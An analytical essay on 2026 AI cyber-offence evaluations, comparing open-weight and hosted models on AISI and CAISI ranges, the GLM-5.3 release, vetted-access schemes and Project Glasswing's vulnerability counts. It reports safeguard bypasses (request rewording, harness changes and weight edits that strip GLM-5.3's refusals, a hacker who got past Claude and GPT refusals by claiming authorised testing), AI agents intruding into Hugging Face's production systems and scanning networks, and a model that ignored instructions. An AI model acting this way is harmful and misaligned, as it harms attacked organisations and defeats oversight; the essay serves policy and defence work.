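Hugging Face could investigate its intruder with GLM-5.2 because anyone can download the model, and attackers can download it too. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that the best open-weight models attacked computer systems about as well as leading hosted models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the lag had been six to ten months.

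The lag matters because no provider can monitor or ban a criminal who runs a downloaded model on private machines. Defenders therefore have roughly the length of the lag to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get similar abilities without a provider's controls. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe expects criminals to use privately run models to manage teams of hacking agents.

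### Seventy short tasks and one simulated company

AISI used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, each testing one narrow skill such as finding a flaw in a program, reverse-engineering software or breaking cryptography. Eighteen suit someone with a technical background and little security experience, 25 suit someone with one to three years in the field, and 19 suit someone with three to ten. The other eight usually require more than ten years. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

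GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well at all four levels of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. AISI chose these 70 tasks from a set of 96 so it could compare the results with those of earlier models. When it ran all 96 with a much larger token limit, each open-weight model again matched the same older models.

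The second test was a cyber range called "The Last Ones", which simulates a corporate network of about 20 machines in four sections. The model starts with access to the network and has to complete a 32-step attack. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Each model made ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each.

GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled. This put it level with Opus 4.5, which was just under seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did not get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model seven months older that was not among the best at hacking even when new.

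The "four to seven months" reflects GLM-5.2's results on two kinds of test, not a margin of error. The model was four months behind on the short tasks and nearly seven behind on the range. The headline figure leaves out DeepSeek's result on the range, which implies a lag of more than seven months.

AISI considers the range weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has only a few ranges. It also can't tell why a model stalls. GLM-5.2 may have lacked the skill for the next step or lost track of what it was doing during a long task. An attacker could more easily make up for the second problem, for example with a hint. *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, found a similar weakness. GLM-5.2 often completed the reconnaissance or an early break-in but did not finish any of the company's multi-stage attacks.

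### What an attempt costs

At the developers' advertised prices, a full run on The Last Ones cost about $85 with either Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On short tasks that GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 both always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17. On those that DeepSeek V4-Pro and Opus 4.5 both always solved, DeepSeek V4-Pro cost 28 cents per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50.

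An attacker could buy 71 DeepSeek runs for the price of one Opus run. The extra runs raise the chance of success if the model fails partly through bad luck, but not if it gets stuck at the same step every time. DeepSeek's low price is therefore an advantage on tasks it can already do, but AISI's ten runs give no sign that more runs would have produced a complete attack on the network.

Prices per run also make unreliable models look cheaper than they are. Martin (2026), in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*, reports that each successful attack by Kimi K3.1 Pro, a newer open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, cost about $42. The model succeeded in three of ten attempts on one of AISI's ranges and in one of ten on a harder version. If failed runs cost as much as successful ones, an attacker would spend about $140 per success on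 the first and $420 on the second. Both sums are still far smaller than the ransom a criminal might demand.

### A shorter lag without a smaller gap

If hosted models are improving faster than before, open-weight models can trail them by fewer months and still fall further behind in ability. AISI also measures the length of cyber task a model can complete on its own with 80% reliability. Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that AISI's estimated doubling time for this length fell from eight months in November 2025 to 4.7 months by February 2026.

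With a doubling time of eight months and a lag of six to ten months, the best hosted models can handle tasks 1.7 to 2.4 times as long as the best open-weight models can. With a doubling time of 4.7 months and a lag of four to seven months, they can handle tasks 1.8 to 2.8 times as long. By this measure, the gap in ability grew slightly while the lag shrank. The calculation is rough because AISI used different tests for the two estimates, but it is a good reason not to assume that the gap in ability is closing.

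The July estimate also compared GLM-5.2 with hosted models from November and February, and hosted models had since improved sharply. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, in three of ten runs. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 soon completed it in two of ten. Shah's *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (2026) reports that by mid-May a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed it in six of ten runs and had become the first model to complete a second range, Cooling Tower. AISI warned that its estimate could not be used to predict whether open-weight models would make the same jump.

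### What the US government's tests found

CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also put GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6, which implies the same four-month lag as AISI's short tasks. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the weights and ran the model on its own servers. It tested the hosted models without the providers' outer safeguards, so their scores are higher than an ordinary customer could expect on work that those safeguards block.

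CAISI relied mainly on two tests. ExploitBench uses 41 flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages and scores how much control a model's exploit gains. CTF-Archive has 285 difficult hacking puzzles.

| Model | ExploitBench | CTF-Archive |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | 21.4% | 39.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1% | 48.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7% | 70.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57.2% | 65.6% |

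The size of the gap depends heavily on the test. GLM-5.2 scored 81% as high as Opus 4.8 on the puzzles but only 56% as high on exploits, and the top two models switched ranks between the tests. The leading models had also switched ranks in 2025, when CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. GPT-5 beat Claude Opus 4 by 27 percentage points on one cyber test and trailed it by one point on another. Kimi K2 Thinking trailed Opus 4 on both, even though Opus 4 was more than five months older. That fits AISI's estimate of the lag in 2025.

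Tests can also be too easy to show a difference. Epoch AI found that scores were close to the maximum on many of the tests people first used to compare GPT-5.5 with Mythos Preview, which made it hard to see that Mythos Preview was much better at developing exploits. Claims that one model nearly matches another, such as the title of Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), about GLM-5.2's successor GLM-5.3, therefore need support from tests that the best models still fail.

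Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, and the British and American institutes tested it together. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the model reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average. GLM-5.2 had reached step 11, and the best American models reached 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of its ten runs, so the other nine ended at about step 15 on average. An open-weight model had finished the range about three months after a hosted model first did, though much less reliably.

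Kimi K3 did worse at writing exploits. It scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2 in the same assessment. CAISI had scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4% two weeks earlier, so differences of two or three points mean little. Kimi K3 did not achieve the most serious result, running code of its own choice on the target, in any of the 41 cases, while the best models did so in 20 on average.

Z.ai narrowed that gap with GLM-5.3, announced in August. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), who work at Anthropic, report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that CAISI rated it the most cyber-capable open-weight model in September. Their own analysis found that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits by itself, as Mythos Preview could five months earlier. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and criticises GLM-5.3's weak safeguards, so a second opinion is useful. Japan's AI Safety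 Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing exploit code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

GLM-5.3 remained weaker at long attacks. Irregular found that it completed three of 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once. That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model, but AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that it still trailed the leading models. The measure is also generous, because one success counts as completing a scenario no matter how many other attempts fail.

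The British and American institutes and Irregular agree that open-weight models trailed in 2026, and their estimates for GLM-5.2 are close. Irregular placed it near Opus 4.6 and the older GPT-5.2, though less reliable, which suggests a lag of four to six months. The three organisations agree less about how much worse open-weight models were, because the gap varies with the skill and the length of the job.

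### Harder networks

AISI then built ranges with stronger defences in consultation with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared Moonshot's newest model with one Anthropic had released in June.

On the first range, Doing Life, every machine runs antivirus software and the network rejects weaker ways of logging in. The model starts inside and has to complete 23 steps. Doing Life Advanced puts the model outside the network, without credentials, and leaves it only a vulnerable website to attack. The machines behind the website have security updates, and users' accounts have fewer privileges. Zero Energy, the hardest range, has no deliberately planted route at all. Faisal (2026), in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*, gives most of the results:

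| Range | Open-weight model | Hosted models |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Kimi K3: 1 of 10 | Best two models: 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 |
| Doing Life | Kimi K3.1 Pro: 3 of 10 | Mythos 5: 2 of 10 |
| Doing Life Advanced | Kimi K3.1 Pro: 1 of 10 | Mythos 5: none |
| Zero Energy | Kimi K3.1 Pro: 0 of 12 | Mythos 5: 0 of 12; GPT-6.2 Astra: 12 of 12 |

Kimi K3.1 Pro's apparent lead over Mythos 5 could easily be luck. In a test of ten attempts, a model with a true success rate of one in five would succeed three or more times in about a third of tests, and at most once in slightly more than a third. The two models' average progress on Doing Life was also similar, with Kimi reaching step 20 and Mythos 5 reaching step 19.

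Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro about four and a half months after Mythos 5, so the lag stayed within AISI's earlier estimate. It published the weights in November, which gave defenders slightly longer. But the abilities of open-weight models became much more dangerous. In July the best open-weight model in AISI's comparison stalled a third of the way through a weakly defended network. By December an open-weight model could sometimes get all the way through a network with antivirus software on every machine.

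Moonshot tried to make the model less dangerous by reducing its ability to write working exploits before publishing the weights (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). AISI did not test exploit development in this comparison, so its results don't show how well this worked. The model could still attack a network containing known weaknesses, and it refused none of AISI's tasks.

The leading hosted models had also improved. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI tested them without their cyber safeguards. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50, though a mistake in the set-up gave the model a head start.

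If the lag holds, an open-weight model should be able to do the same in the first half of 2027. The NCSC expects open-weight models to gain the abilities of today's best hosted models during that year.

### What a simulated network leaves out

None of these ranges had people defending it, and the models were not penalised for setting off alerts. The antivirus software on Doing Life is the closest that AISI's published tests come to a live defence, but blocking a file is very different from noticing the attempt and disconnecting the machine, as a security team could.

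As a hypothetical example, suppose each of the 32 steps in The Last Ones had a 5% chance of triggering an alert that a defender acted on. An attacker able to complete every step would finish undetected only 19% of the time. A model that completes six in ten runs without defenders would then complete about one in nine.

Hosted models have not improved much at avoiding detection. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 100% on simulated network attacks, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 100% on finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85%. On evasion it scored 52%, up from 51%. It also failed to break into any fully hardened target. A range without defenders measures network attack and exploitation skills but not evasion.

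Other features of the tests make the models look weaker than they might be in an attacker's hands. AISI did not tune its set-up for the open-weight models and thinks it probably underestimated them slightly. It also tested each model alone. Lebovic (2026) ran two open-weight models on ten practice targets in *DeepSeek v4 thinks different, which increases open-weight hacking capabilities*. DeepSeek V4 Pro was weaker than GLM-5.1 but approached the targets differently, so the two could achieve more together. The token limit may also have held the models back, since performance in AISI's May tests was still improving when runs reached 100 million tokens. Hosted models had the same limit, so removing it would not necessarily shorten the lag.

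Failing on a range doesn't show that a model is safe, either. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved the Zero Energy range, but in July one of its agents ran code on Hugging Face's production systems by repeating a method that another agent had found. AISI's newer ranges also contain no cloud services, which were central to that intrusion.

Attackers can choose easier targets than AISI's hardest ranges. In November the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks, all using familiar weaknesses. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, says the agency attributed the lower cost of such attacks largely to hacking frameworks combined with either cheap open models or illegally resold access to hosted ones. Attackers who use a reseller don't have to wait for open-weight models to catch up, although the provider may still detect and block them. A lag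 of four to seven months doesn't protect a company with an unpatched web shop, like the invented Larkfield Tiles, because attackers can already download models good enough to exploit it.

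## GLM-5.3 and the dispute over who should have strong cyber models

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, a month after Hugging Face had used the previous version, GLM-5.2, to investigate its intruder. Z.ai then held back the weights for about two weeks while it finished its security checks and strengthened the safeguards. Baptista and Chen, reporting for Reuters, quote Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, who said he knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese lab had publicly given safety as its reason for delaying an open release.

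### A two-week delay

During the delay, Z.ai let selected partners use the model. It also announced a longer-term "trusted access" programme, which would limit the most sensitive cyber functions to verified users. Z.ai said it had trained GLM-5.3 to reject malicious tasks and had built systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work.

Most of these measures protect only Z.ai's own service, since someone who runs the downloaded weights can leave out the screening. The restricted tier has the same weakness, because Z.ai can't withhold a function from people who already have the weights that perform it. Axios reports that Z.ai acknowledged it couldn't control how people modified or used the published model.

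By 2 September the weights were public, and Hugging Face showed 94,403 downloads of the full model and 441,348 of a smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*. The full model needs data-centre hardware, but jyn (2026), in *we have a year to fix security everywhere*, estimates that Flash can run on equipment costing $5,000 to $15,000. The full model's licence allows people to use, modify and sell the model, with one added condition for businesses that sell access to it.

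It is unclear how far Z.ai intended to build such a capable hacking model. In its model card, *GLM-5.3*, the company calls the cyber ability "emergent" and writes that it developed "faster than we expected". But Z.ai had also deliberately trained the model on cyber tasks. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, suggests that Z.ai wanted a model that was good at finding flaws, and that the same training made it much better at exploiting them than the company had planned.

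### How well the safeguards held

On 29 September Anthropic, whose Claude models compete with Z.ai's, published a test of GLM-5.3's safeguards. The model refused when asked directly to attack a critical system. Fasano and colleagues then used simple techniques to get past the refusals in simulated settings, and succeeded between 64% and 100% of the time. Vonk (2026), in *Open weights, no brakes*, describes three approaches, with 50 runs for each variant:

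| What the testers controlled | How often GLM-5.3 complied | Could a customer try it on hosted Claude? |
|---|---|---|
| Only the wording of the request | 64% | Yes, but Claude refused |
| The software running the model | 92% | No |
| The weights themselves | 100% | No |

With 50 runs, the true figure for the first approach could be from about half to three-quarters. This uncertainty matters little in practice because an attacker who fails can try again or switch to a more reliable method.

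Anthropic reports that the same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Two of the three approaches failed because customers can't reach the parts of the system they would need to change. This is an advantage of hosting, but it means only the first row compares how well the two companies trained their models to refuse. Cover stories have also worked on Claude outside the laboratory. The 2025 espionage group used one, and *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a hacker who broke into at least 14 companies with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 by presenting his work as authorised testing. In more than 1,000 sessions, the two models flagged a total of ten violations, and each time he got what he wanted by rewording the request. Both cases involved older models than the ones Anthropic tested.

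Anthropic spent about $4,400 on computing to remove most of GLM-5.3's refusals, and estimates that an experienced team would need about $1,200. The altered model refused between 2% and 12% of clearly harmful requests, down from over 90%, and did no worse on science questions. Most criminals would not have to pay for this, because other people put modified versions online within days of the release.

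Anthropic has an obvious interest in these results, and Vonk points out that its report ends by asking governments to test GLM-5.3's successors. He also contrasts Anthropic's finding that GLM-5.3 built exploits almost as often as Claude Mythos Preview with the US government's estimate that GLM-5.3 trailed the best American models by about four months. The two are more compatible than he suggests, because Mythos Preview was four months old when Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. The safeguard results are believable without trusting Anthropic, since Z.ai had already conceded that it could not control modified copies. Anthropic's summary of the release as "without meaningful safeguards" is fair when the user is a determined attacker, but harsher than the evidence supports when someone uses the model as supplied and asks directly.

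### What vetted users get

Anthropic and OpenAI keep their most capable cyber models on their own servers and choose who can use them. Anthropic's Mythos 5 is Claude Fable 5 with the cyber safeguards removed. Anthropic shares its Mythos models with selected defenders through Project Glasswing. In early June it planned to admit more security professionals at intervals, after consulting the US government, according to *Anthropic says these topics are too dangerous to let its Fable 5* (2026).

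Soon afterwards Anthropic took Mythos 5 offline at the government's demand, in a dispute over the seriousness of a newly found way around the model's safeguards. SecureWorld's *Alert* reports that the interruption lasted about two weeks. On 26 June the US commerce secretary allowed Anthropic to restore access for roughly 100 vetted American critical infrastructure operators, federal agencies and cyber defence firms, most of which were already in Glasswing. OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face's production systems 15 days later.

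OpenAI's scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, admits security firms and other enterprises. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* describes members using GPT-5.4-Cyber, along with $10 million in grants towards the cost of access. OpenAI had made the next version, GPT-5.5-Cyber, more permissive by late June, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026).

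Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program is more relevant to someone handling a break-in. Anthropic revised it in October, three months after its models blocked Hugging Face's requests. The programme relaxes the restrictions without removing them all, and its incident response tier has the two-day target for applications. Larkfield Tiles, the invented wholesaler, is neither a federal agency nor a security firm, so it has a much better chance with this programme than with Mythos 5.

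### The case for giving defenders the weights

Vetting favours large organisations, but much of the software they use comes from small groups and volunteers. The Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026) cites estimates that between 76% and 99% of commercial codebases contain open-source components. A volunteer who maintains one of those components would not have been on a list of 100 vetted organisations, even if all 100 depended on it.

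Z.ai argues for GLM-5.3 on the grounds that open-source developers and small security teams should have advanced tools without depending on a few providers. It announced a programme, Open Source Shield, to audit selected projects and give defenders access to the model. It also says its models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, including over 1,000 that it rates high or critical.

Control is a better reason for open release than the need for scanning, since Z.ai could have run those audits without publishing any weights, and a hosted provider could offer free scans to every maintainer. A maintainer with a downloaded copy doesn't need anyone's approval, can keep unpublished flaws private, and can carry on working if the provider raises its prices or a government intervenes. In June, even approved defenders suddenly lost access to Mythos 5, a hosted model, for two weeks for reasons unrelated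 to anything they had done.

Supporters also argue that open models help keep power from becoming concentrated. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change considers this the clearest argument for them, according to Newsroom America (2026). If a few companies decide who may use the best cybersecurity tools, they also decide, in effect, whose systems get checked first.

Having a model's weights still does not guarantee that it will follow instructions. AsiaOne reports that Irregular found GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions in tests separate from its simulated attacks. A maintainer who let such a model change code unsupervised would be taking a risk even if no attacker were involved.

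### The Open Secure AI Alliance

On 27 July, less than two weeks after Hugging Face disclosed its intrusion, the chip company NVIDIA and other technology companies launched the Open Secure AI Alliance to develop and share open security tools. Its stated mission is to give defenders everywhere "open, frontier tools they can trust and control". NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance for AI Safety* lists Microsoft, Amazon, CrowdStrike, Cisco and Hugging Face among the partners, but not Anthropic, OpenAI or Z.ai.

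The alliance says defenders need both open and hosted models. It accepts that people can weaken an open model's safeguards or use it in attacks, but argues that closed models carry such risks too. The Linux Foundation, a partner, concedes that open weights also have "distinct" risks, because no developer controls them after release and modified versions can be hard to trace. Both organisations ask policymakers to treat open models as defensive assets. The alliance warns that blanket restrictions would weaken defence and leave everyone relying on a few closed providers.

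Both also use Hugging Face as their main example, and both overstate the role of open models in it. Hugging Face's security team cut off the intruder's access, and GLM-5.2 then helped to work out what had happened. NVIDIA writes that the company used the model to "contain the intrusion", and the Linux Foundation writes that it could fix the problem "only because of" open models. The case is good evidence that defenders need a model that will read their logs, but it provides little evidence about stopping an attack in progress.

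Much of the partners' contribution is software to put around a model. NVIDIA published a research harness meant to make agents' behaviour easier to test and trace, and a program that limits what an agent can see and do. A company can use tools like these whichever side is right about open weights.

On 4 August the Linux Foundation published a request for comments on the alliance's draft SAFE guidelines for sharing information about incidents. NVIDIA's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency* describes a system that would confidentially collect reports of AI incidents and near misses, inform those affected, look for safeguards that keep failing and publish recommendations. By then the alliance had more than 120 members.

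Such a system might have helped before the July attack. OpenAI's staff saw agents using a message board in May and scanning an internal network in June, and other companies could have learned from either episode. But because reporting would be voluntary, Hugging Face would have benefited only if OpenAI had recognised those episodes as worth reporting and chosen to report them.

NVIDIA also has money at stake, since it sells chips used to run open-weight models. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, wants the United States to develop more open-weight models. Dario Amodei, whose company Anthropic sells access to closed models, favours more caution.

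### Why Anthropic and OpenAI want to keep control

Anthropic and OpenAI object to open release mainly because a developer loses control of the copies that other people run. If Z.ai discovered that a criminal group was using GLM-5.3 against hospitals, it could release a safer version, but the group could keep using the old one. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, warned on 17 August that open-weight models with near-leading cyber skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape", and linked to Z.ai's launch page.

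Another reason to value hosting, according to Saxe, is that attackers who use a hosted model leave the provider a record of their methods, aims and targets, which a later investigation can expose. He thinks this risk discouraged many attackers from using AI agents, and that GLM-5.2 removed it. Anthropic's discovery of the 2025 espionage campaign supports his claim that attackers leave such a record, because the company could reconstruct the group's actions from its own data.

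Uren's account of one hacker shows the risk of relying too much on model providers' records. The hacker used two hosted models against at least 14 companies. The providers had records, but these can't protect anyone until someone realises they are worth reading. Investigators identified him because he had edited his CV on the compromised server he used to launch his attacks.

Saxe wants companies to give defenders and security vendors the best hosted models rather than keep strong models scarce. He accepts that some attackers would get in as well, because the providers watch those models around the clock. This is a stronger proposal than limiting access to a short list of approved organisations. It would preserve the records and help far more defenders, though they would still have to hand their data to the provider.

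### If the spread can't be stopped

Uren calls keeping dangerous models away from criminals an "unwinnable battle". He wants governments to prepare for anyone being able to run a model as capable as Mythos 5 on a desktop computer, and to focus on securing government and private systems. He thinks guardrails can't keep criminals from misusing models, because a criminal's request may look the same as a legitimate tester's unless the model knows the user's intent.

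His argument is weaker against vetted access than against ordinary guardrails, because checking who a customer is before answering supplies some of the missing context. The check can't prove good intent, but it makes a false cover story harder to pass off, since the company can ask for evidence.

Delaying the spread of a capability can be useful even if it spreads eventually. The blogger jyn argues that Glasswing and OpenAI's similar effort, Daybreak, are running out of time, and wants the whole industry to use the leading models to fix flaws before criminals catch up. That plan relies on defenders having better models than attackers for a while. In July, AISI found that open-weight models lagged by four to seven months, which is long enough to fix many important programs but much too short to replace old equipment.

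In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) revisited his early October claim that an accidental release of Mythos Preview's weights in April would have been "more or less fine", with more incidents but no sudden change in risk. His main evidence had been that little seemed to have happened in the month since Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights. A burst of critical vulnerability disclosures, "Black October", followed later in October, along with reports of more hacks. By 30 October he still largely stood by his view but was nervous about it, and he thought "fine" would understate the disruption to anyone who had not expected a difficult period.

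Lambert's original evidence was weak because a month is very little time for criminals to adopt a model and for victims to discover the results. But the October disclosures don't refute him either. A published vulnerability means somebody found a flaw and reported it, and defenders use the same models to find flaws. To settle the question, investigators would need to know how many successful intrusions used open-weight models and would have failed without them. That is hard to find out, because an attacker who runs a model privately leaves no records with a provider.

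### Could vetted access have served Hugging Face?

With advance approval, Hugging Face would probably have avoided most of the refusals. It is a well-known company with a security team, and its work was the kind Anthropic's incident response tier is meant to cover. It might still have had trouble with some requests, because it had to submit large amounts of real attack code.

Applying after the break-in would have been much less useful. If staff had applied on Monday 13 July, the day they cut off the agents, and Anthropic had met its present two-day target, they would have had an answer on Wednesday, a day before Hugging Face published its disclosure. GLM-5.2 did the analysis in hours. Hugging Face would have spent two more days not knowing what the agents had taken. The delay alone would not have let the intruder back in, because the team could cut off access and replace credentials without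 a model.

Confidentiality is harder to solve. A vetted user's logs still go to the provider, and these logs contained stolen credentials. Removing the credentials first would have required much of the analysis for which the company wanted the model, because a plain search had missed most of them. Replacing every credential before sending the logs would have made the stolen ones useless, but the logs would still have shown the provider how the company's internal systems worked.

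Some companies would accept that risk, especially those that already store their data with a large cloud provider. Hugging Face had less reason to, because it had the hardware and staff to run GLM-5.2 itself. For a company without either, vetted access arranged in advance may be the only realistic way to get a strong model quickly.

### Does an investigator need a model that is good at attacking?

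The Linux Foundation argues that defenders need models with "equivalent capability" to those that attackers use. Hugging Face, however, analysed the attack with a less capable model, GLM-5.2. CAISI rated GLM-5.2's cyber skills on par with those of a hosted model from February, while the intruding agents ran on newer OpenAI models. GLM-5.2 did not need to be able to carry out the attack to explain it, though it had the advantage of working from the agents' own log.

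Analysing an attack and devising one draw on the same knowledge, but models don't gain the two skills in a fixed proportion. A model that knows nothing about stealing credentials will not recognise a theft in a log. On Z.ai's figures, Kimi K3 was nearly as good as GLM-5.3 at finding flaws (80.0% against 84.5% on one test) but much worse at exploiting them (32.2% against 54.4% on another), although an index of general ability rated the two models equal. Developers therefore seem to have some choice about how much attack skill to build in, particularly if DeepLearning.AI's article is right that GLM-5.3 gained its extra skill through rewards for exploitation.

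Some defensive jobs may not need a large model. NVIDIA reports that CrowdStrike adapted a small open model to write search queries for security logs, with 96% accuracy in internal tests, and that another small model beat much larger ones at sorting alerts. These are the companies' own results on narrow tasks, but they suggest that a firm like Larkfield could automate part of an investigation without keeping a model on its premises that is capable of serious cyberattacks.

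So Hugging Face's experience is a good argument for open-weight models about as strong as GLM-5.2, which anyone could download before August, but a much weaker one for GLM-5.3, whose largest cyber gains were in exploitation.

The needs of software maintainers give Z.ai a better argument. Turning a suspected flaw into a working attack is a standard part of defensive research, as Baptista and Chen note, because it shows which flaws are dangerous and whether a repair works. A model that could do this would greatly help a maintainer with hundreds of reports and little free time, but it would also help criminals. Moonshot compromised by weakening Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to develop exploits before releasing it. Maintainers who use that model get less help proving that a flaw is serious, while anybody with enough computing power can try to train the ability back in.

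## Project Glasswing and the race between patching and exploitation

Anthropic started Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 so that selected defenders could find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had a model of similar strength. Anthropic (2026) named Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the founding partners. About 50 organisations initially had access to Claude Mythos Preview, which the public could not use. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more organisations in June, many of them in fields such as power, water and healthcare.

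The head start was short. Anthropic predicted in June that many other AI companies would have such models within 6 to 12 months. Z.ai published the weights of one such model, GLM-5.3, within about three months.

### From a suspected flaw to an installed fix

By 22 May the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in their own software, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 400 of them. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's update does not give the total number of flaws the partners fixed.

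Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself, and this work is much better documented. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, recorded some of the early counts, and Anthropic (2026) gives the latest:

| Open-source flaws | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
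| Patched by maintainers | 97 | 629 |
| Installed by users | Unknown | Unknown |

The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number without one tripled from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500. Anthropic had not yet reported 87% of the candidates to anyone.

The first delay comes from checking. Six outside security firms reproduce each flaw, judge its severity and write a report, and by November they had reviewed only 17% of the candidates. The next delay comes from the maintainers, some of whom asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. In May Anthropic said a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. That average presumably covers only the 75 flaws already patched, out of the 530 serious ones Anthropic had reported, so it leaves out the slowest cases.

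Organisations fix their own code much faster than open-source projects do, because a company can order staff to make a repair, while an open-source project often depends on a volunteer finding the time. Business customers used a publicly available model, Claude Opus 4.7, to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) describes a similar effort inside Anthropic, though a "security issue" may be much less serious than an exploitable flaw.

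### How many findings were real and serious

By November, the outside firms had confirmed 94.2% of the findings they had reviewed. This rate includes flaws that had already been reported and flaws that the maintainer is unlikely to fix, so it overstates the share of findings that were both new and likely to be fixed.

The severity ratings are also doubtful. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Patrick Garrity (2026), a researcher at VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, compared the ratings for findings that both Claude and the maintainers had assessed. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. If the partners' 10,000 flaws were rated in the same way, perhaps only half to two-thirds of them are that serious.

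In October Anthropic launched a scanner that lets maintainers request a scan and sort the results themselves. By November, 63% of all reports had gone to maintainers without an outside check. The scanner removed Anthropic's bottleneck partly by moving the sorting to maintainers, who had less time for it. Poireault (2026) writes in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer program curl, had analysed 34 of the 45 reports he received. Nineteen were not vulnerabilities and six were minor.

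VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) calls the results a "staggering failure" because Anthropic's public ledger marks only 217 of 37,966 findings as fixed. That comparison is too harsh, since maintainers can't fix flaws that nobody has reported to them. Anthropic's dashboard also counts 629 patches as of the same date. Garrity noticed a similar mismatch in September and suspected that nobody was checking the ledger properly.

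VulnCheck also points out that attackers have exploited only two of the 442 published vulnerabilities it credits to Anthropic. It takes this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. But the number would also be low if defenders found and fixed flaws before attackers could use them, so it isn't enough to determine whether Anthropic exaggerated.

The duplicates are more worrying. The ledger listed two duplicates in September and 1,670 in November. Some may be flaws that Claude found twice, but Garrity thinks other people are finding and fixing flaws while Anthropic's reports wait. If so, attackers could find them too.

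In June, Schneier complained in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that outsiders had to take Anthropic's word for its findings. The ledger partly addresses this by giving a cryptographic fingerprint for each finding, so anyone can later check that Anthropic has not changed the details.

### How long a system stays exposed

A system is exposed from the time an attacker has a working exploit until its owner installs the fix:

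exposure = max(0, t_fix − t_exploit)

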